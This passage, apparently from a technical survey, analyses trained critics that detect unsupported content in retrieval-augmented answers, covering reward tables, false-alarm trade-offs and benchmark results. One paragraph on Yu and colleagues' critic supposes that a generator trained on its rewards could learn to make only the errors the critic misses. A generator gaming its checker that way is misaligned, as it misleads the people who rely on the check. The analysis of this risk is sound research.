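Adding the span reward raised the overall score from 44.43 to 50.38, with gains on all three tasks. Verdict F1 rose only from 77.40 to 78.08, which suggests that a critic can learn to recognize a faulty answer without learning to locate the error.

SFT stayed ahead on question answering by more than seven points, but it fell below the untrained model on the business descriptions, which heavily affect the overall score because they contain most of RAGTruth's faulty answers. Reinforcement learning transferred better to a new task here, even though SFT learned one of the familiar tasks better. For whole-answer verdicts on the business descriptions, the untrained model beat both, with an F1 of 85.41 against 83.94 for the model trained with the full reward and 65.09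 for SFT.

The other two span papers also show the smallest or least certain gains on question answering, the task closest to ordinary RAG. Each row of this table compares critics from the same paper.

| Span F1 on question answering | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, 7B | 51.3 | 55.0 (GRPO), 56.4 (CAPO) |
| Su and colleagues, 14B | 53.9 | 54.8 (CAPO) |
| Dong, Bai and colleagues, 4B | 59.5 | 59.3 (GRPO), 60.1 (CAPO), 63.9 (SOPO) |
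| Yu and colleagues, 4B | 61.3 | 53.6 |

SOPO, which adds a teacher, is the only method that leads SFT by more than four points without a large spread between runs, and that lead comes from one training run. SFT is still a serious option for a team that has marked spans and only needs to check question answering.

Yu and colleagues built their critic to supply rewards for training a generator. An answer earns points for good writing only if the critic finds no unsupported span in it. Otherwise, it loses points in proportion to the share of text flagged. With Qwen3-4B as the generator, the share of answers flagged as unsupported on a set of multi-hop questions fell from 3.29% to 1.02%. Yu and colleagues caution that the same critic gave the rewards and counted the errors. This critic missed 35% of the faulty answers on RAGTruth's question answering, and the flagged share would also fall if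 the generator learned to make only the kinds of errors the critic misses.

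## Training the critic to avoid false alarms

The bias toward flagging nothing was accidental in Su and colleagues' experiments, and they corrected for it. Xiao and colleagues, however, wanted a critic that leans toward accepting answers. In their system, CRITIC-R1, the generator answers the question again when the critic objects, so a false alarm can lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. With an untrained 3-billion-parameter critic, this happened often enough to lower answer accuracy from 48.6% to 46.8% on HotpotQA and from 51.6% to 48.4% on Natural Questions.

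### Four fields and a teacher's labels

The generator is Qwen2.5-7B trained with Search-R1, a reinforcement-learning method that teaches a model to search and reason before it answers. The generator searches once, receives five passages, and writes its reasoning and answer. The critic, a Qwen2.5-3B model, reads all of this and fills in four fields. The fields might look like this for an answer that credits Thomas Bouch with the Forth Bridge:

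| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | INCORRECT (the alternatives are CORRECT and UNSURE) |
| Location | The final answer (it could also be the reasoning or a numbered passage) |
| Reason | Passage B has John Fowler and Benjamin Baker as the designers. |
| Fix | Take the designers' names from Passage B. |

The labels for 5,000 HotpotQA examples come from a vote among several critiques by the teacher model, which sees the reference answer. Among the critiques with the winning verdict, the program keeps the one that scores highest for its keywords, reason, fix and location. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but not those the teacher makes every time. The teacher's fix can also depend on knowing the answer, which the critic may be unable to work out from the passages.

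After a short round of SFT on these critiques, GRPO runs in two stages. The first rewards the critic for its format and verdict and penalizes trivial or generic feedback, such as "search again" with no mention of what to search for. The second adds bonuses for the location, reason and fix, but only if the verdict matches the label. Without that condition, the critic could be rewarded for a plausible explanation of an error that isn't there.

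The reason earns its bonus through word overlap with the teacher's reason. If s is the overlap, between 0 and 1, the bonus is

bonus = maximum × (e^(βs) − 1) / (e^β − 1)

where β controls how steeply the curve rises. With β = 3, for example, an overlap of one half earns only 18% of the maximum. The fix works the same way, except that its score also counts keywords. An accurate explanation in different words therefore earns little. FaithLens avoids this by testing whether the explanation helps another model reach the right verdict.

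### What the verdict rewards teach

The reward for the verdict depends on the teacher's label.

| Critic's verdict | Reward if the label is CORRECT | Reward if the label is INCORRECT | Reward if the label is UNSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORRECT (passes the answer) | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| INCORRECT (flags the answer) | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| UNSURE | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

A false alarm costs 1.7 points compared with the right verdict (from 0.7 down to −1.0), and a missed error costs 0.8. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is wrong with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. Its expected rewards are then

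- CORRECT: 0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p = 0.7 − p
- INCORRECT: −(1 − p) + 0.5p = 1.5p − 1
- UNSURE: −0.1

If p is the critic's estimated probability that the answer contains an error, flagging the answer has a higher expected reward than passing it only when 1.5p − 1 > 0.7 − p, which means p > 0.68. A critic that is 60% sure of an error should therefore still output CORRECT. The bonuses in the second stage can lower this threshold. For example, if a correct flag received an extra 0.5 and a correct pass received nothing extra, the threshold would fall to 0.57.

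UNSURE is never the best choice. Even at p = 0.68, where the other two verdicts are least attractive, each earns 0.02. When the teacher's label is UNSURE, the critic still earns more by saying CORRECT. A critic that ignored the answer and said CORRECT 70% of the time and INCORRECT 30% of the time would beat UNSURE under each of the three labels, averaging 0.19, −0.06 and 0.01.

This reward discourages the critic from abstaining, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as allowing the critic to abstain when uncertain. *TIAR* (2026), on teaching models to decline questions they can't answer, discusses a scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so abstaining is best when confidence is below 50%. A reward of 0.1 for UNSURE would have had a similar effect in CRITIC-R1, making UNSURE the best verdict for p between 0.60 and 0.73.

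The threshold of 0.68 is based on expected reward, but GRPO standardizes rewards within each group. If three of four sampled verdicts are right, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, whether it is a false alarm or a missed error. The heavier penalty for false alarms therefore disappears when a group contains only CORRECT and INCORRECT verdicts and the outputs differ in nothing else, as Su and colleagues' smaller reward for silence did. Examples that the teacher labels UNSURE still push the critic toward CORRECT, because that verdict always gets the highest reward on them. The paper has no run with equal penalties, so it's unclear how much of the critic's later caution comes from the reward table.

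Other reward designs can also make a critic too reluctant or too eager to seek changes. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang et al., 2025) trained critics for math problems. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was right, the critic became conservative and encouraged the generator to leave its answers alone. When a correction earned 1.0 and a preserved right answer only 0.2, the critic became aggressive and put more right answers at risk of being changed. Each critic improved at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, but got worse at judging the other. *Critique-RL* solved this by first rewarding correct verdicts equally on right and wrong answers, then adding a reward based on the revised answer.

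CRITIC-R1 never revises an answer during the critic's training, so the critic gets no reward for a fix that works. *ReCrit* (2026), on scientific reasoning, rewards the outcome directly. The reward is 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, −1 when a right answer becomes wrong, 0.6 when a right answer stays right, and −0.1 when a wrong answer stays wrong.

### Fewer flags and fewer false alarms

Xiao and colleagues tested the critic on HotpotQA and on four question sets it had not trained on: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA (questions about people, places and works) and ASQA (ambiguous questions).

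| | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five, untrained | 67.5% | 33.1% | 12.9% |
| Average of five, trained | 74.0% | 17.7% | 4.6% |
| HotpotQA, untrained | 68.8% | 30.1% | 17.0% |
| HotpotQA, trained | 79.1% | 16.7% | 5.0% |
| Natural Questions, untrained | 73.3% | 31.1% | 10.9% |
| Natural Questions, trained | 71.9% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

Training cut the false-alarm rate by almost two-thirds and recall by almost half. The trained critic misses more than four of every five wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy, calculated from the averages, is 56.6%, down from 60.1% before training.

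Most of this change seems to come from the critic flagging fewer answers overall, and it got only a little better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In signal-detection theory, d′ measures that ability separately from the tendency to flag, and is 0 for a critic that guesses. If the critic's levels of suspicion for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the averages give a d′ of 0.69 before training and 0.76 after. On HotpotQA, the training set, d′ rose from 0.43 to 0.68, but on Natural Questions it fell from 0.74 to 0.63, and even precision fell slightly. A stricter threshold on the untrained critic's confidence might therefore have achieved much of the same result outside HotpotQA, though Xiao and colleagues didn't test one.

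### Harmful edits and answer accuracy

The ablation shows what each stage of training contributes. "Corrected" is the paper's rate of edits that fixed a wrong answer, and "harmful" is its rate of edits that made a right answer wrong. Accuracy is the share of final answers that a language-model judge accepted.

| Critic | HotpotQA corrected | HotpotQA harmful | HotpotQA accuracy | Natural Questions corrected | Natural Questions harmful | Natural Questions accuracy |
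|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48.6 | – | – | 51.6 |
| Untrained | 2.6 | 23.1 | 46.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 48.4 |
| First stage only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 48.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 53.3 |
| Both stages | 28.2 | 1.8 | 50.6 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 57.5 |

After the first stage, the critic makes few harmful edits but also corrects few answers. Most of the corrections come from the second stage, which rewards the diagnosis. The rate of harmful edits falls from 23.1% to 1.8% on HotpotQA, but only from 4.3% to 4.0% on Natural Questions.

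Average accuracy across the five datasets rose from 58.0% to 61.0%. The generator's instructions include a warning that the critique may be wrong, along with directions to solve the question again and ignore unsupported advice. These instructions may account for some of the protection against bad critiques, but they aren't enough by themselves, because the untrained critic still lowered accuracy.

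The rates of corrected and harmful edits can't be shares of all answers. If they were, accuracy on HotpotQA would have risen by 26 points, but it rose by only 2.0. On Natural Questions, the first stage produced slightly more harmful edits than corrections, yet accuracy rose by 1.7 points. Some of these small differences are probably noise from sampling the generator's answers.

### More corrections than flags

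In another of the paper's tables, the trained critic leads to the correction of 38.9% of the wrong answers on HotpotQA, although it flags only 16.7% of them. This may be because UNSURE verdicts also trigger revision, but the paper doesn't specify whether they do.

In the table, successful corrections also make up 51.7% of the triggered revisions. Dividing 38.9 by 51.7 gives about 75 revisions for every 100 wrong answers, which means that about 39% of all answers were revised. Based on the recall and false-alarm rate, INCORRECT verdicts cover only about 11% of all answers. UNSURE verdicts would have to account for the other revisions, about 28% of all answers, even though Xiao and colleagues report that training made this verdict rarer.

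The accuracy figures make this explanation very unlikely. Correcting 38.9% of the wrong answers would add 20 points, so revision would have to make enough correct answers wrong to lose 18 points and leave a net gain of 2.0. Nearly every revision would then have changed whether the answer was correct, which is implausible and conflicts with the low rate of harmful edits.

The HotpotQA figures fit together better with different denominators. If 38.9% is the correction rate among only the wrong answers that the critic flagged, corrections add 3.3 points and false alarms remove 1.3, which gives the reported gain. But corrections should then make up less than 38.9% of all revisions, because the revisions also include false alarms. The reported 51.7% would make sense only if the researchers excluded revisions that returned the same answer.

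This reading doesn't fit Natural Questions, where it would raise accuracy by only about two points and the reported gain is 5.9. INCORRECT verdicts cover about 12% of answers there, and 39.4% of revisions succeed, so revising only those answers could add at most 4.6 points. UNSURE verdicts may well have triggered some of the revisions on that dataset. No single reading fits both datasets, so the correction rates are best used only to compare the trained critic with the untrained one, which scored 33.9% on HotpotQA by the same measure.

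### A critic or more training for the generator

The 5,000 examples could instead have gone toward improving the generator. Xiao and colleagues compared the two uses.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | Natural Questions accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 48.6 | 51.6 |
| Generator after further training | 50.5 | 51.7 |
| Original generator with the trained critic | 50.6 | 57.5 |

On HotpotQA, the critic and the generator are tied. The generator's score averages two test runs, which scored 49.6 and 51.4, and the better run beat the critic. On Natural Questions, the critic leads by 5.8 points, much more than the 0.5-point difference between the two generator runs. The Natural Questions result is better evidence for a separate critic, and it also suggests that what the critic learned carries over to other questions.

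However, the comparison favors the critic in some ways. The generator had already trained on these questions, so it had less to learn from them. The critic also learned from the teacher's explanations, and using it adds a second model and a second attempt at some questions. A generator that answered twice and chose between its answers would be a useful baseline. Word overlap with the reference answers gives weaker support for the critic, because the critic raised it by only 0.8 points on Natural Questions, while the two runs of the further-trained generator differed by 6.4 points.

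### The rerun of AlignRAG and Self-Refine

Xiao and colleagues also ran AlignRAG, whose critic learns from pairs of weak and strong answers, and Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes its own answer. Both methods produced answers that scored far below the generator's unrevised ones.

| Accuracy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | ASQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 51.6 | 48.6 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 66.1 |
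| Self-Refine | 25.6 | 36.6 | 54.2 | 21.2 | 48.3 |
| AlignRAG | 35.4 | 43.6 | 41.2 | 34.2 | 47.3 |
| CRITIC-R1 | 57.5 | 50.6 | 76.3 | 51.6 | 69.2 |

Wei and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, AlignRAG raised accuracy from 60.2 to 65.9 on Natural Questions and from 18.5 to 33.7 on HotpotQA. The two sets of experiments differ in almost every way.

| | Wei and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
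|---|---|---|
| AlignRAG's critic | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Training data | 10,000 examples from five datasets, without HotpotQA | 5,000 from HotpotQA for CRITIC-R1; not specified for AlignRAG |
| Base generator | Ordinary instruction-tuned models | Search-R1 version of Qwen2.5-7B |
| Retrieval | Retriever chosen for each dataset | One retriever for all |
| Accuracy | Match with the reference answer | Verdict of a language-model judge |

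The starting accuracy probably matters a lot. When a generator gets only 18.5% of HotpotQA right, revision can fix many answers and spoil few, but at 48.6% it can spoil many more. The smaller critic may also have written worse advice. Because of these differences, the results can't be compared directly, and the rerun is weak evidence of how AlignRAG would perform with its own 8B critic.

The rerun's scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. On TriviaQA, AlignRAG's answers score 71.1 on word overlap with the reference answers, close to the unrevised generator's 74.9, but their accuracy is only 41.2. Their average similarity in meaning to the reference answers is 42.7, compared with 84.8 for the unrevised answers. Answers that share most of their words with the reference should be closer to it in meaning. The scores may come from different parts of the output, such as a short extracted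 answer for one measure and the whole revised text for the others. On HotpotQA, AlignRAG beats CRITIC-R1 on word overlap, by 47.1 to 46.3.

### When missed errors cost more

Xiao and colleagues argue that a missed error generally does less harm than a false alarm when the system revises answers. Whether this holds depends on how the generator responds. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong without intervention, r the share of wrong ones that intervention repairs, and d the share of right ones that it spoils. Then

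change in accuracy = p · r − (1 − p) · d

which is positive when p > d / (r + d). If the system revises only flagged answers, p is the critic's precision. The threshold of 0.68 in CRITIC-R1's rewards would be right for a generator that spoils flagged right answers about 2.1 times as readily as it repairs flagged wrong ones. The untrained critic's results on HotpotQA suggest a ratio at least that high. Its precision was 68.8% and it still lowered accuracy, which implies a ratio above 2.2 if only INCORRECT verdicts trigger revision.

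Vasudev and colleagues studied agents, models that work through a task in several steps, and had a critic intervene when it predicted failure. Given one failing and one successful case, the critic would rank the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet even under the best setting, one agent's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 64.0% to 38.5%, while another's was unchanged. The critic intervened mid-task, when an interruption can disrupt reasoning that was going well, so the damage may be greater than when a critic checks a finished answer.

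Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026), in *Return or Revise?*, found a case where caution would have a serious downside. Their generator first answered about 26,000 questions without any passages, then revised every draft using retrieved evidence. The table shows break-even points calculated from their results for two search methods, alongside Vasudev and colleagues' pilot test in a simulated household, where the agent usually fails.

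| Setting | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even share of wrong answers | Actual share | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, dense retrieval | 6.4% | 17.7% | 27% | 53% | +6.3 points |
| Questions, reranked retrieval | 6.5% | 25.5% | 20% | 53% | +10.4 points |
| Simulated household tasks | 56% | 12% | 82% | 89% | +4.7 points |

With drafts like these, revising everything is much better than revising nothing, and a critic that caught only 17.7% of the errors would lose most of that gain. Some revisions still did harm. For example, the generator changed its answer for Henry VIII's second wife from Anne Boleyn to Anne of Cleves, although the top passage confirmed the first answer. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a model to predict when revision would help. It kept at least 94% of the repairs and improved results by 1.1 to 1.3 points over revising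 everything, but it let through 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. CRITIC-R1's generator reads the passages before the critic reviews its answer, so its revisions have less new evidence to use.

False alarms matter more when a flag leads directly to an edit. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) checked the claims in 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. The claim checker had a recall of 86% but a precision of only 40%. Of the 176 answers that human annotators had marked as clean, the system edited 83.5%. Its strictest option deleted every flagged claim, which left an average of 64.3% of each answer's text. According to all three language-model judges, deletion removed more unsupported content than any other option, so the loss might be acceptable where safety comes first. But Mulakkayala and colleagues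 did not measure whether the shortened answers were still useful.

If the critic only warns a reader, a false alarm wastes some of the reader's time, while a missed error may go unnoticed. At the average rates across CRITIC-R1's five datasets, if half of 1,000 answers were wrong, the untrained critic would miss 335 errors and raise 65 false alarms, and the trained critic would miss 412 and raise 23. The trained critic is better only if a false alarm is at least 1.9 times as harmful as a missed error. For most warnings, a missed error seems likely to be more harmful, though the trained critic would compare better if fewer answers were wrong.

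People also stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) accepted somewhat lower recall for OpenAI's code reviewer so that programmers would trust it. They weigh the expected savings from a correct comment against the time needed to check a comment and the damage from a wrong one. They prefer to catch as many errors as possible and tolerate more false alarms when automated checks are used to train a code generator.

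Medical researchers tend to favor recall when a clinician reviews every flag. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), on models that answer questions about medical images, takes this position and notes that errors about polyps can be directly harmful, while a misidentified landmark is less immediately dangerous. A critic's threshold could reflect such differences. If missing a polyp error is ten times as bad as a needless review, flagging is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 11 (about 9%), far below the 68% in CRITIC-R1's reward table.

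Running a checker more than once is another way to raise recall. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a single run missed half of the detectable errors. The paper recommends three runs where recall matters, which costs a few cents per question. The system also rewrote some correct content, so the paper recommends sending disputed claims to a human reviewer. Accepted claims that a separate judge disputed were wrong more than twelve times as often as randomly chosen ones.

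## How much trained critics catch on shared tests

Most critics trained on labels showing whether evidence supports an answer have been tested on one or both of two shared benchmarks, RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact. RAGTruth tests whether a critic can detect an error in an answer and whether it can locate the exact words that are wrong. LLM-AggreFact tests whether it can judge single claims correctly. A critic can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so scores should be compared separately for each task.

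### Noticing a faulty answer

Yang and colleagues compared prompted and fine-tuned models on RAGTruth's test set, which has 2,700 answers, 900 for each of its three tasks. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-4o without written reasoning had 90.9% recall and 53.6% precision, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on RAGTruth's training answers had 77.4% recall and 80.6% precision.

These averages don't show how often each model flags a sound answer. The published recall figures are consistent with 160 faulty answers in question answering, 204 in summarization and 579 in the business descriptions. With those counts, the false-alarm rates can be calculated from recall and precision.

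| Task | Share of answers with an error | GPT-4o: recall | GPT-4o: precision | GPT-4o: false alarms | Fine-tuned 7B: recall | Fine-tuned 7B: precision | Fine-tuned 7B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 18% | 88.1% | 32.6% | 39% | 74.4% | 76.3% | 5% |
| Summarization | 23% | 87.3% | 56.0% | 20% | 66.2% | 74.2% | 7% |
| Business descriptions | 64% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 68% | 91.7% | 91.2% | 16% |

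GPT-4o has its highest precision on the business descriptions, even though it wrongly flags two-thirds of the sound ones. Its precision is high there only because most of the descriptions are faulty.

When GPT-4o reasons before giving its verdict, its average recall drops to 83.1% and its precision rises to 68.3%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 scores similarly, with 87.7% recall and 63.8% precision when it reasons first. Part of the gap between prompted and trained models probably comes from RAGTruth's labeling conventions, which a fine-tuned critic learns from thousands of examples. The same six language models also wrote both the training and test answers, so the fine-tuned critic was trained on their typical mistakes.

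Published F1 scores on this test are calculated in two ways. Yang and colleagues average the scores for the three tasks, while Dong, Bai and colleagues pool all the answers before calculating one score, which gives the business descriptions the most weight. The same predictions from RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned detector from 2024, score 78.0 when averaged and 83.9 when pooled. Pooling Yang and colleagues' results as well makes the critics' scores comparable.

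| Critic | Year | Pooled F1, whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 2024 | 63.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 2024 | 78.7 |
| RAG-HAT | 2024 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 2026 | 84.3 |
| The same model after one round of self-play | 2026 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 2026 | 84.7 |
| SOPO, 4B | 2026 | 84.8 |

Whole-answer detection has therefore improved by only about a point since RAG-HAT, and the elaborate training methods score nearly the same as ordinary SFT. Mistakes in the human labels may partly explain this plateau.

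### Finding the exact words

Progress in locating errors has been clearer. In 2024, Niu and colleagues reported a span F1 of 52.7 for their fine-tuned Llama-2-13B and 28.3 for a prompted GPT-4-turbo. The later results in this table come from a comparison by Dong, Bai and colleagues, which also pools the three tasks.

| Critic | Recall | Precision | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 60.9 | 18.4 | 28.3 |
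| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 50.2 | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 71.1 | 30.7 | 42.9 |
| o3, prompted | 63.2 | 43.8 | 51.8 |
| CAPO, 14B | 56.3 | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 54.0 | 64.9 | 58.9 |
| SOPO, 4B | 59.8 | 67.3 | 63.3 |

GPT-5 finds more of the unsupported text than any other system here, but about 70% of the text it flags is supported. SOPO has the best balance between finding unsupported text and avoiding false flags, though it still misses 40% of the unsupported characters, and a third of the characters it flags are supported. On question answering alone, LettuceDetect-Large, an open-source detector from 2025, is slightly ahead of SOPO, with a span F1 of 64.4 against 63.9.

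These rankings depend heavily on one corpus, RAGTruth. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), which introduces a new span-level benchmark, identifies RAGTruth as one of only two earlier benchmarks that cover several tasks and have human-marked spans.

### The eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact covers a much wider range of text. It gathers claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported by a given document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists 29,320 test claims in eleven datasets. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) gives the labels for a sample of 45 development claims from each dataset, which shows roughly how common unsupported claims are. The table's last column gives the balanced accuracy of nimble-v4-max, the top single model on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026.

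| Dataset | Source of the claims | Test claims | Unsupported in sample | Top single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 16% | 67.6 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 60% | 78.6 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 13% | 73.3 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of council meetings | 772 | 16% | 82.4 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and their cited pages | 358 | 78% | 87.1 |
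| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | 1,710 | 76% | 89.0 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 18% | 75.9 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Claims from chatbot answers | 1,566 | 84% | 80.2 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 18% | 60.4 |
| LFQA | Long answers to open questions | 1,911 | 53% | 89.0 |
| RAGTruth | RAG answers, summaries and descriptions | 16,371 | 9% | 90.5 |

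The leaderboard averages the eleven test-set scores without weighting them by the size of each set. One claim from WiCE therefore counts as much as 46 from RAGTruth, and a critic's rank is weak evidence of how well it checks RAG answers in particular.

### Scores on two versions of the benchmark

The research papers and the public leaderboard use different versions of LLM-AggreFact. Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on Seo and colleagues' cleaned version and measured macro F1. Their published averages include a twelfth dataset, the multi-hop test HoVer. Yang and colleagues' average for Hallucination Self-Play excludes HoVer, so the last column shows the other averages recalculated without it.

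| Critic | Published average | Average over the eleven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens, 8B | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Hallucination Self-Play, 4B | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 76.3 |

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter. The twelve datasets have only about 1,200 test examples combined, so sampling alone could move an average by about two points in either direction. The cost difference is more convincing, since checking all the examples cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and about 10 cents with FaithLens. FaithLens also scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, the much larger model that generated its training explanations.

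The best scores are lower on the original labels with balanced accuracy as the measure. Nimble-v4-max averages 79.45 and Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, reaches 79.51, a statistical tie. GauntletScore asks two models questions about each claim and consults a third unless both are confident that the document supports the claim. It counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. Its main advantage is on the full-length articles in AggreFact-CNN, where it scores 76.5 and the next best system on the leaderboard scores 70.1.

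The top systems all score about 60 on the original version of ExpertQA, where guessing would score 50. On the cleaned version, FaithLens has a macro F1 of 79.6 and GPT-5.2 has 82.6. The measures and samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that many apparent failures on the original version come from wrong or ambiguous labels.

### Models from late 2026

Do Rosario and Atef ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on their 495 development claims and compared it with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8 and Jev's was 73.3, using the original labels and the usual average over datasets. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, 187 times as much as Jev.

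The two models make different mistakes. GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims, while Jev accepted 23.2%. For missed errors, this supports do Rosario and Atef's conclusion that Jev is the more permissive guard. Their other figures imply that GPT-6 Astra also rejects more supported claims, about 27% compared with Jev's 18%. Jev gave slightly more correct verdicts overall, 395 to 388, but a difference of seven could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra gained only 0.3 points in balanced accuracy at a higher reasoning setting, but the prompt told it not to write out any reasoning, which may have limited the gain.

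Hobbs and Hinson found that each of the first two models GauntletScore consults, when used alone, caught about 67% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 11% of the supported ones.

### Errors and domains that remain hard

Summarization has the most missed errors of RAGTruth's three tasks. SOPO finds 46.2% of the unsupported characters in summaries, 61.6% in question answering and 65.0% in business descriptions. Across all tasks, Niu and colleagues' detector was better at finding evident errors, such as a wrong name, than subtle ones that shift the meaning of the source.

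Dong, Bai and colleagues examined the difficult cases more closely. The shortest errors, often a wrong number or date, can be found by matching the answer against the source. Slightly longer phrases that distort the logic were much harder for a critic trained with plain GRPO, which had a span F1 of only 0.309 on them, compared with SOPO's 0.557. Both figures are rough, because this group covers half a percent of the samples, at most about 14 answers. Answers with exactly one error were also harder than the researchers expected, because a critic tends to flag sound text around the error. Scores generally fell as the source documents got longer.

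The same researchers tested SOPO on datasets it wasn't trained on. Trained only on RAGTruth, it averaged a balanced accuracy of 75.9 on the other ten LLM-AggreFact datasets. Nimble-v4-max averages about 78 on those ten, so most of SOPO's skill transfers to new material. The CAPO version averaged 75.3 and plain GRPO 72.6. The version of SOPO that the researchers stopped training early did no better than CAPO. On HaluEval, which mixes synthetic and natural errors, SOPO's accuracy was only 69.8%.

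Code is harder to check than ordinary documents. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter detector on code, software tool output, and documents. The detector's span F1 was 0.689 overall but 0.602 on answers from coding agents. These answers often contain new code with no counterpart in the source, and some of their errors are misunderstandings of what the user wanted, which comparing facts won't reveal.

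Scientific citations are difficult even for recent general models. In *RefVerifier* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra judged 100 citations. Its best accuracy was 73% with the dataset's own evidence and 64% with the top three passages. More reasoning made almost no difference when the model used the dataset's evidence. In medicine, the small checkers that Ji and colleagues trained had an F1 of just 52.8 on supported claims, so they are weak on these as well as on contradicted claims.

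### What a score means in use

Precision on a benchmark doesn't carry over to a system with a different share of unsupported claims. If π is that share, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

A hypothetical critic might have a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is lower than that of any late-2026 model above. If 300 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, it would correctly flag 225 of them and wrongly flag 35 supported claims, for a precision of 87%. If only 50 were unsupported, it would correctly flag about 38 and wrongly flag about 48, and precision would fall to 44%.

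The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of claims in an answer. If a critic wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an answer with ten supported claims is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The table shows the same calculation for the measured rates.

| Critic | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision, 30% unsupported | Precision, 5% unsupported | At least one false alarm in ten sound claims |
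|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 75% | 5% | 87% | 44% | 40% |
| One of GauntletScore's first two models | 67% | 11% | 72% | 24% | 69% |
| Jev | 77% | 18% | 64% | 18% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 27% | 58% | 15% | 95% |

The measured rates come from noisy labels and a mix of unusually difficult datasets, so the last three rows may be too pessimistic for an easier application. They also assume that false alarms are independent, which is a simplification. False alarms probably cluster, because claims in one answer share the same passages and writing style. At the same average rate, clustering would leave fewer answers with any false alarms but put more in each affected answer. If false alarms were independent, keeping the chance of any in a ten-claim answer down to 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per claim.

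Current generators make errors often enough to need checking, but rarely enough that a critic's precision becomes a problem. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from the software company Vectara, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had unsupported content in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries in October 2026. The share of unsupported claims should be lower, because a faulty summary usually also contains supported claims.

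The generator also affects how many errors remain after checking. Niu and colleagues used their detector to choose between answers from two models, accepting only answers with no flagged text. With Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the share of answers with an error fell from 52.4% before checking to 19.3% of those accepted, and 122 of the 450 questions had no acceptable answer. With the same detector and a stronger pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the share fell from 9.8% to 4.8%, and two questions had no acceptable answer.

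A team that wants to use a critic therefore needs a labeled sample of its own generator's answers, with enough sound claims to measure a low false-alarm rate. With 100 sound claims and a true rate of 5%, the team would typically see between one and nine false alarms.

### Evidence sets and abstention

A critic could also avoid mistakes by declining to judge claims it is unsure about, but this works only if it tends to be less confident when it is wrong. To test this, Do Rosario and Atef sent the claims on which Jev was least confident to GPT-6 Astra. Sending the same share of claims at random worked about as well, so Jev's confidence was little help in choosing which claims to send, at least in this small sample.

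Jenkins and Cardei take a different approach in their November 2026 paper. Their sets of supporting and refuting passages, called conformal evidence sets, come with a guarantee about what a system shows to a reviewer. The support set works as follows:

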